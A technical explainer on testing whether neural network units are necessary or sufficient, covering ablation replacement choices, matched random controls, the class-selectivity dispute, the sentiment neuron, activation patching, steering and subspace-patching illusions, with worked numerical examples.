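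For each unit in the last layer before the output of three image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found the image patches that gave the lowest totals. They then pasted one of these patches into a corner of the 100 images that activated the unit most. In VGG19, this lowered the average activation on those images from 2.98 to 0.94, while a random patch lowered it only to 2.68. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.03 with a low-total patch and to 0.16 with a random one. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.24 with a low-total patch and to −0.18 with a random one.

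An earlier extension of Network Dissection allowed labels such as "water but not river", but these labels don't reliably identify concepts that lower a unit's activation. When Hesse and colleagues pasted the excluded concepts into images, activations fell no further than they did with random patches. A unit's activations can fail to overlap with rivers in a collection of photographs even if rivers have no effect on the unit.

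They also looked at units that were important for particular classes in ResNet-50. In several examples, a unit that responded to one breed of dog was suppressed by features of a similar breed, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger. They examined these examples by eye and did not count how common the pattern is. If it is common, near misses are useful for checking recall as well as precision. A photograph of a Border Collie beside a Leonberger belongs to the category "Border Collie" but may not activate a Border Collie unit, so a test set with only one dog in each image would overestimate the unit's recall.

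## Removing the unit to test whether it is necessary

The lamp unit in the earlier table matches its category perfectly, but the network does not need it. To learn this, researchers have to remove the unit's activity and see what the network can no longer do. The result depends heavily on the activity they substitute, and a poor choice can make an important unit look useless, or the reverse.

### The procedure

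Suppose the claim is that an image classifier needs a certain channel to label birds. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the inputs. They should include many birds and many near misses, and none of them should have played a part in finding the channel.
2. Choose the behaviour to measure, such as the share of bird photographs that the network labels "bird", or the score it gives that label.
3. Choose the replacement value.
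4. Run the intact network on every input and record the behaviour.
5. Run it again, overwriting the channel's activations with the replacement value as soon as the network computes them. The weights stay the same, but all later layers now work from the altered value.
6. Repeat step 5 with randomly chosen channels from the same layer. This is the matched random control.

The damage is the difference between the results of steps 4 and 5. It supports the claim only if it is clearly larger than the damage in step 6.

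Removing a direction takes a little more work because its value depends on many neurons. Let v₁ to vₙ be its weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and let s be its value on the current input. To change that value to c, the tester adds (c − s)v₁ to the first neuron's activation, (c − s)v₂ to the second, and so on. This doesn't change the layer's value along any direction at right angles to this one.

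### What to put in the unit's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which overwriting a unit can harm a network. In deletion, the later layers lose the information that the unit carried about the input. Only this kind of harm is evidence about whether the network needs the unit. In spoofing, the new value misleads the later layers. It may make the network treat a photograph of a bus as if it showed a bird, or it may clash with the activity of other units and put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

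An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A unit activates at 30 on photographs of birds, which make up a tenth of the set, and at 20 on all the others. The later layers copy this number to the output, and the damage is the average change in the output.

| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead the later layers | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The unit's variation and its usual level | Zero may be far from any value the unit normally takes | 21 |
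| Average over the dataset (here 21) | The variation | The average may lie between the usual values, where the unit never is | 1.8 |
| Value from another input, drawn at random | The link between the unit and the current input | A normal value may contradict the other units | 1.8 |
| Constant that minimises the damage (here 20) | The variation | Even the best constant may suggest something false | 1.0 |

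None of the four replacements depends on the current photograph, so all four delete the same information, and the differences in damage come entirely from spoofing. The optimised constant always does the least damage. A replacement drawn at random does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

Li and Janson measured these differences in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives the apple to somebody, and the model has to supply "John". They removed attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole layers of neurons. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average, and 17.7% as much as a random value. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing.

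Finding the best constant requires a small training run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average and adjusts it in up to 1,000 small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. Training stops early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

The tester can also choose the other input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Replacing some activity with its value from "The Louvre is in" removes only the information about which landmark the sentence names. Taking the value from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead removes information about the language. Zero ablation would remove both without showing which mattered. For a bird unit tested on a photograph of a bird on a branch,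 a good source would be a photograph of the same branch without the bird. However, the removal is only partial, because the replacement still carries information about everything the two inputs share.

The choice of replacement can decide the result. The earlier table lists the brake unit, which suppresses the label "bird" on everything except birds, as necessary because average ablation abolishes that label. Zero ablation changes nothing on bird photographs, where the unit is already at zero, and other photographs keep their correct labels because nothing in them leads the network to predict "bird". Li and Janson's measure would give this unit no importance because replacing its activation with a constant of zero does no damage.

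Experiments have not shown any one replacement value to be the safest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that setting units to their averages did clearly more damage than setting them to zero in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A likely reason is that many units in such networks are inactive on most inputs, so zero is a more normal value than the average. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two in networks that score a chatbot's answers, and chose zero because averages gave more variable results. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided zero because it can lie outside a neuron's normal range, and used values from a matched input instead. They then repeated the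 experiment with zeros and averages and got similar results. Such agreement is better evidence than any general argument for one value, so it makes sense to try at least two.

### Why a continuous score is better than accuracy

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every label, and a language model does the same for every possible next token. The option with the highest score is the model's prediction. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest score, so it misses any change in the scores that leaves their order the same.

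Suppose "Rome" is 5 points ahead of "Paris", its only serious competitor, and three units each contribute 2 points to that lead. If the lead is d, the probability of "Rome" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

| Units removed | Lead of "Rome" over "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 99% | right |
| one | 3 | 95% | right |
| two | 1 | 73% | right |
| three | −1 | 27% | wrong |

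Measured by accuracy, removing any one unit alone appears to have no effect, and the whole effect appears to come from whichever unit is removed last. The lead falls by 2 at each removal, which is exactly what each unit contributes. Probability is also misleading, because the same 2-point loss lowers it by 4 percentage points at the first removal and 46 at the third. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of measure matters in real models as well. When they looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL involved in recalling facts, activity at the last token of the subject's name stood out much more with probability than with the difference in scores.

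Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference in scores most, but they warn that it can change when either score changes. If a removal damages the network so badly that all its scores become about equal, the difference falls to about zero, much as it would after the loss of a "Rome" unit. The tester should therefore look at both scores separately. Accuracy is still worth reporting because it shows whether the damage is large enough to change the network's answers.

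### Matched random controls

Almost any interference with a network does some damage, so the tester needs to know how much removing an ordinary unit would do. If the candidate were an ordinary unit, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that removing it did more damage than removing any one of 99 randomly chosen units of the same kind. This holds only if the tester did not choose the candidate for the damage its removal does on those same inputs.

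The units removed as a control should match the tested units in more than number. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studied a small set of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, and tested several explanations for the collapse. One was that the neurons belonged to especially important parts of the model, so a control removed equal numbers of random neurons from each type of part. Another was that the neurons mattered only because their weights were large, so a second control removed the neurons with the largest weights. Both controls did some damage, but neither caused the collapse.

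When the unit is a direction, the size of the change also matters. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the squared length of the activation vector. A direction that tracks a concept may account for far more, so removing it changes the layer more, whatever the direction represents. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore scales down the removal of its emotion directions, separately for each sentence, until the change is the same size as in the random control.

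Disrupting random neurons as a control cannot show whether the damage is specific to the category. That requires comparing the damage across tasks. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a tiny set of neurons whose disruption made a model with more than 1.1 billion neurons collapse completely. Disrupting these neurons would do more damage than disrupting random ones in a test of birds, Arabic script or arithmetic, because the model needs them for everything.

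### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units most selective for one class matter most to an image classifier. They used a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), their CIFAR-10 network and a 50-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed each unit's selectivity for the class that activates it most, then set the unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose.

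The researchers calculated the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. This is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. It was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing others. The researchers concluded that selective units may be unnecessary or even harmful, and that studying them may be a misleading way to understand a network. They noted that the result might not extend to simpler features, because they had measured selectivity only for whole classes.

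In the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also measured accuracy on each class separately. They used an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, so that its activation was zero on every input. Removing a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the units in that layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

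Both results can be true because of how overall accuracy works. Every class has 200 test images, so the overall drop is a plain average:

overall drop = (drop in class 1 + … + drop in class 365) / 365

"Youth hostel" and "bedroom" lost 38 points between them, which accounts for 38/365, or about 0.10 points, of the overall drop. The overall drop of 0.2 points equals 73 points summed across all 365 classes, so the other 363 classes lost about 35 points between them, or about 0.1 each on average. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 points. Removing a unit that lowered every class's accuracy by half a point would reduce overall accuracy more, though the change would be hard to notice in any single class.

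Zhou and colleagues found this pattern across the layer. Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but it reduced accuracy more for the worst-hit class. The largest of 365 per-class drops will always look impressive, partly by chance, so as a control the researchers removed random directions instead of units and again measured the drop for the worst-hit class. Those drops were smaller, which is good evidence that the units are specialised.

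The averaging argument explains less about the original experiments than it might seem, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes. If removing a unit abolished recognition of one class, overall accuracy would fall by about 10 points, which is hard to miss. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found such a drop in a digit network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 19 mainly damaged recognition of the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on each of four digits by more than 80 points. Selective units can thus be important and still rank below units that serve many classes.

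Depth may explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. In that network, selectivity rose from layer to layer, while removing units did more damage in early layers. Those two trends alone would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage when all layers are pooled. Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation within each layer and found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, while the later layers showed none.

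A class may also depend on several units. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units greedily, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Class accuracy fell by an average of about 28% after five units were removed and over 40% after ten, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the random sets were not chosen by searching for the most harmful combination. A stricter control would apply the same search to random directions and measure both results on new images. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to come from the search alone, and it suggests that the network recognises a typical scene with a modest group of units.

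Later work has supported both findings. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units from another 50-layer ImageNet network and again measured overall accuracy. Removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle parts of the network. It did more damage in the last part, as expected so close to the output.

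Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend a hypothesis that fits the class-by-class approach. If the network needs a curve-selective unit, removing it should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. They still consider selectivity in single units a possible "red herring", mainly because networks trained to have less of it in other experiments lost little or no accuracy.

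The averaging problem has since reappeared in language models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested neurons selective for the roles that phrases play in a sentence, such as who acts or where the action happens. In its test data, 55.8% of the examples were of one role and only 5.6% were of locations. A 10-point drop on locations would therefore lower a weighted average by about half a point, so the paper treats the separate scores for each role as the better test.

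### The sentiment neuron

The best-known candidate for a single neuron that represents a concept in a language model is the sentiment unit described in OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit took clearly different values at the end of positive and negative film reviews. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers inferred that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. They also found that fixing the unit's value made the model write mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews, depending on the value, which is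 evidence about sufficiency.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether the sentiment neuron was necessary by training classifiers on the model's units with and without it, using four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
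| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. The researchers also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers did better on the Stanford collection than the sentiment neuron alone. Radford and colleagues were therefore right that one unit carries nearly enough information to classify a review, but wrong to infer that the other units carry little of it.

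This experiment does not show whether the language model uses the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier each time, so the classifier could learn to use the remaining units, while the language model kept its sentiment neuron. Thomas and French's study of the monkey has the same limitation. Leavitt and Morcos overstate the result when they call it a minimal effect on the network's own ability to detect sentiment. To test that, researchers would have to hold the neuron at a neutral value while the model predicts text, and check whether the model becomes worse at continuing an angry review in an angry tone.

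Later studies have intervened on models as they run, but they measure different effects. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that one direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of models, and that intervening on it affects their behaviour. A concept that once looked like the property of one neuron may therefore be better described as a direction across many neurons. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a similar direction, which separates pleasant from unpleasant, from three models as they processed text. A classifier trained beforehand on the intact activations then became worse at recognising sentiment, whereas removing a random direction of the same size lowered its score by at most 0.88 points. Because the classifier could not retrain, the result shows that it depended on the direction, but the test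 measured a separate classifier and not the model's own output.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the highest-ranked neurons in each layer to zero while a model produced emotional text. Removing two to four neurons per layer sharply lowered the emotion score, which measures activity along the model's internal direction for that emotion. Removing up to 128 lowered it little further. This suggests a nearly localised code, but it doesn't show how much the text changed.

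The clearest recent evidence on behaviour concerns groups of neurons. Han and colleagues studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons they estimated to matter most, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Replacing these neurons' activity lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks of the same type, compared with 2.5 points on tasks of different types. Broad abilities therefore depend on small fractions of a model's neurons, but even the smallest of these groups contains more than a thousand neurons.

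### When removal changes nothing

Removing neurons often does no damage. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that in most of its experiments, removing about 400 neurons from one layer, roughly half of it, did not increase errors. When the researchers instead shifted the neurons' activations towards values typical of a different category, changing relatively few neurons was enough to alter the output, and the errors were closer to those they expected. The neurons could therefore affect the output even though the model could work without them.

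A null result is evidence against the claim that a unit is necessary. If the network still labels a good range of bird photographs "bird" after the unit is removed, it does not need that unit's variation to produce the label on such photographs. Larger tests give stronger evidence. If the label changes on none of 200 bird photographs, the true share that would change could still be as high as about 1.5%, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of cases. With 20 photographs, it could be as high as about 14%. The tester should also confirm that the intervention works, for example by removing the whole layer and checking that the network fails.

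Before concluding that the unit has no role, researchers need to rule out other explanations for the lack of effect. The right answer's lead over the other answers may have shrunk without changing the label. Performance may have dropped sharply on one class but barely changed when averaged over hundreds of classes. The value used to replace the unit's output may have been close to its normal value on the test inputs, as zero is for the brake unit. Other units may carry the same information. Meyes and colleagues found that removing units 12 and 19 together made their network misread more than half of all sixes that it could still read after losing either one alone.

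A unit that a trained network can lose without harm may still have been important during training. Ranadive and colleagues removed selective units at different points in training and found that, in most parts of the network, these units mattered more during the first few passes through the data than later. Discouraging selectivity from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but discouraging it only after the first five passes left accuracy about the same as usual.

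## Inserting the unit's activity to test whether it is sufficient

The flight unit in the earlier table is sufficient for the label "bird" but not necessary for it. A removal test would miss its effect on the label, so researchers also have to add activity to the unit and see what changes. Researchers use the term "sufficiency test" for three different experiments.

| Experiment | What the tester does | What a positive result supports |
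|---|---|---|
| Patching | Copies the unit's activity from a run on a bird photograph into a run on a photograph without a bird | The unit's natural activity is enough to change the answer, given the rest of the activity in the second run |
| Steering | Sets the unit to a chosen value | Later layers produce "bird" when the unit has that value, whether or not any photograph would give it that value |
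| Keep-only test | Replaces the activity of all the other units in a layer or in the whole network | The unit can support the label "bird" without information from those other units |

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. If no photograph activates a unit, patching it has no effect, but steering it may still produce the label. A unit that works only in combination with others may pass the patching test and fail the keep-only test.

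### Patching step by step

Suppose somebody claims that a unit in a language model represents landmarks in Paris. The prompts that Heimersheim and Nanda use as their example provide a simple test:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the unit's activation at the landmark's name. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the scores of "Rome" and "Paris". This is the destination run.
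3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the unit's activation with the saved value. Later layers then work from the altered value.
4. Compare the scores of the two cities with those from step 2.
5. Repeat with other pairs of landmarks, and with matched random units.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

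The patched run usually gives scores somewhere between those of the other two runs. To express the result on a common scale, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* divides the change that the patch causes by the whole difference between the two prompts:

effect = (patched lead − destination lead) / (source lead − destination lead)

Here the lead is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the lead, and an effect of 1 means the patch raised the lead to its value for the Louvre. The scores below are invented.

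| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (Louvre) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Destination (Colosseum) | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Patched | 12 | 13 | −1 |

The effect is (−1 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 0.4. The model still answers "Rome", but inserting this one unit's activity closed 40% of the gap.

As in removal tests, general damage can distort the lead. If another patch lowers "Rome" from 14 to 9 and leaves "Paris" at 9, the effect is 0.5, even though "Paris" has not risen. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular danger when inserting activity, because the wrong answer starts well ahead of the right one.

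### Choosing the contrasting input

A patch can transfer only information that differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find units that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss a unit for political leaders, even if the model relies on that unit for every such sentence, because the unit's activation is about the same in both prompts.

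Small changes to a sentence can test for different properties. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right continuation is "Mary", the second name. The table shows three sentences to contrast it with.

| Names in the other sentence | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John, who comes second | The name, but not its position |
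| Mary and John … John gave | Mary, who comes first | The position, but not the name |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John, who comes first | Both |

As in a removal test, the two inputs should differ in the category and in as little else as possible. If the source shows a gull over the sea and the destination shows a lawn, a successful patch may have transferred the sea rather than the gull. For a unit that represents Arabic script, the inputs should be the same sentence in Arabic letters and in a Latin transcription. A single pair isn't enough, because any pair will also differ in some accidental way.

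Some researchers make the destination input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name. *Towards Best Practices* compared this with swapping in another landmark, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Patching whole layers of neurons produced a peak two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names. In the task with John and Mary, noise also made an attention head that helps detect the repeated name look harmful. The paper suggests that noise puts the model into an abnormal state and disrupts its usual mechanisms, but it doesn't conclude that the results from noise are wrong. Swapping is also preferable for testing a category because noise destroys everything the model could have computed from the name, so a successful patch doesn't show which property it restored.

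### The Nobel Peace Prize example

Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical mechanism to show why a unit that passes a patching test may be only part of the explanation. In their example, a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the score of "Prize". No other component affects the completion. The contrasting prompts are random word pairs, such as "green lamp".

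The head, the neuron and the initial representations of the two words are all necessary, because the model no longer produces the answer when any of them is replaced with its value from "green lamp". Copying in the other direction, from "Nobel Peace" into "green lamp", gives a different result.

| What the tester copies | What reaches the neuron | Does the model answer "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
| The head's output | "Nobel" and "lamp" | no |
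| The representation of "Peace" | "green" and "Peace" | no |
| The neuron's activation | "green" and "lamp", but the patch overwrites the result | yes |

The neuron passes because its saved activation already depends on both words. Copying that activation carries over the effects of all earlier computation in the source run, including the head's output. The head and the word "Peace" each fail on their own because the neuron needs both (an AND arrangement).

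Units in later layers therefore have an advantage in patching tests. The final score for "Prize" would pass perfectly, but that wouldn't show that the model's understanding of Nobel prizes is located there. A positive result shows that the unit's activity is enough from that point onwards, but not that the unit recognised the category by itself, so it is fairer to compare the unit with others in the same layer.

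Path patching can help find the earlier steps. It sends a copied value to only one chosen later part of the network, while every other part receives the original value. In the example, restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". Researchers can also compare prompts that differ in only one of the two words to find which part depends on that word.

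### Steering

In steering, the tester sets the unit to a value, or adds a multiple of a direction to the layer's activations, and observes how the output changes as the value or multiple increases. This does not need a source run. Researchers used steering to produce favourable reviews with OpenAI's sentiment neuron and to make Claude identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a network that generates pictures of churches. They switched on 20 door-associated units at chosen places in the picture. Doors appeared in plausible places, such as where there had been a window, and their size and style varied with the location. Activating the same units on a tree or in the sky produced no door. The 20 units are therefore sufficient for a door only in a suitable context. The variation in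 the doors is also evidence that the units represent something more general than one fixed pattern of pixels.

Because the tester chooses the value, steering shows how later layers respond to the unit but not what normally activates it. Setting a unit to a value it never takes on photographs of birds could still make the network output the label "bird". It makes sense to record the unit's activations on members of the category first, steer within that range, and report any stronger settings separately.

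### Keeping only the unit

In the same study, the researchers also ran a keep-only test on a classifier for 365 kinds of scene. The classifier's last convolutional layer has 512 units, which they ranked by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. They ranked the units on training images and ran the test on new ones. The task was to separate ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

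| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |
| All except those 20 | 53.5% |

The 20 units were nearly sufficient for this task, and the rest of the layer could barely replace them. Results for the other classes were similar, with accuracy falling by an average of 3.6% when only the 20 most important units for a class remained. But keeping only the ski-resort units reduced accuracy across all 365 classes to 2.1%.

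However, the four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. So a group of units can be sufficient for recognising a category even if no single unit in it represents that category. The test also applies only to this layer, because the earlier and later layers remained intact.

In language models, researchers usually apply the test to a circuit, which is a set of parts thought to perform a task together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes the standard version, in which the model runs on a normal sentence while activity from a contrasting sentence replaces the activity outside the circuit. The circuit passes if the model's answer stays the same. The test is demanding because circuits often include less than 5% of the model's connections.

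A single unit will rarely pass a sufficiency test. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how language models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. The researchers kept the outputs of chosen attention heads and replaced those of all the others at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the right answer's margin. No single head could have been enough, because the answer required 1.3 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability) and no head contributed more than 0.2. If the contributions add up, the answer requires at least seven heads.

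The circuit with 189 heads did better than the intact model, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the list of heads was complete. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some heads consistently make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves these out can match or exceed the full model's score even if it includes only some of the heads that help, which they call an unsolved problem. It is therefore worth checking what the test removed when a circuit scores above 100% of the full model's score.

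### Activity that the network never produces by itself

Inserted activity, like replacement values in a removal test, can make later layers respond abnormally and so produce the right answer for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15, which may take it far outside its natural range.

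Copying a neuron's activation from one input to another can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, even if each activation does. Suppose the activations of two neurons on bird photographs always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). They are (1, 0) on one photograph and (0, 1) on another. Copying the first neuron's activation from the first photograph into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because its distance from the centre is √2, or about 1.41. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single neurons can produce such unnatural combinations unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common ways of intervening on directions and learned features, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

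This does no harm if later layers give no weight to the difference. It matters if the altered activity produces the answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed an example in which four neurons, h₁ to h₄, feed three later ones:

p = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

q = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

r = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network labels an input A if p + q + r is above zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. The tester subtracts the average activations for B from those for A and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B input's activations.

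| Input | h₁ to h₄ | p | q | r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B inputs now have the label A, so the direction appears to be sufficient. But the first input gets its label entirely from r, which is zero on every natural input. Its result shows that the network can produce A this way, but is no evidence that it does so on natural inputs. Inserting the average activity for A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), would give the label B, because p, q and r are all zero for that activity.

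Grant and colleagues also show that an abnormal change to the activations can leave the answer unchanged in one context and alter it in another. They recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations from their natural range. They stress that how much an abnormal change matters depends on the claim. A direction can control the output even if it does so through an unnatural route, but such a route is a serious objection to the claim that the network uses this direction to recognise A.

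*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) turns this advice into an automatic check for reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers. The software measures how far patched activations lie from natural ones, accounting for how the natural ones vary together. It flags a patch if both this distance and the patch's effect are large. The flag is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the patch is misleading, since an unusual activation can still work through the normal route.

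### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching along a direction carries a further risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an "interpretability illusion". They illustrate it with a network that takes a number x and returns the same number. It has three hidden neurons:

- H1 has the value x, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it has no effect on the output.
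- H2 always has the value 0, but its outgoing weight is 2, so it would affect the output if it were active.
- H3 has the value x and an outgoing weight of 1, so it does all the work.

The tester patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the tester copies | H1, H2, H3 after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
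| the direction H1 + H2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Only the first two neurons matter for the last row. Written as (H1, H2), the source is (5, 0) and the destination is (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction sets the destination's sum H1 + H2 to the source's value, 5, and leaves its difference H1 − H2 at 1. The only point that meets both conditions is (3, 2). H2 is 0 in all natural activations, but the patch sets it to 2, and the outgoing weight turns that 2 into the missing 4.

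The diagonal direction varies with the input only because of H1 and affects the output only because of H2. Copying it has the same effect as copying H3, although neither H1 nor H2 contributes anything when the network runs normally. Patching a direction or learned feature can therefore give a misleading result. Patching a single neuron cannot mislead in quite this way, because if it changes the output, the neuron must both vary with the input and affect later layers.

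Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They searched for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, choosing the one that most changed the model's answer when patched. They did this once in the neurons of a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to this task, and once in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the average lead is zero.

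| What they copied | In the layer's neurons | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that has no influence on later computation. (For the residual stream, the researchers counted only influence on three attention heads known to use the signal.) If the direction is a genuine representation, removing this part should not change the effect. Removing it changed the effect very little in the residual stream, but eliminated most of the effect in the layer's neurons. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer.

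Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The search even found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that a patch can succeed even if training has not put the concept in that layer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the small network, even H3 has a disconnected part, because raising H3 by 2 and lowering H2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, patching H3 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

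This calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5, but so does rescaling the remainder of the misleading direction H1 + H2. The test therefore cannot separate genuine from misleading directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since describing the hidden layer with different axes can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

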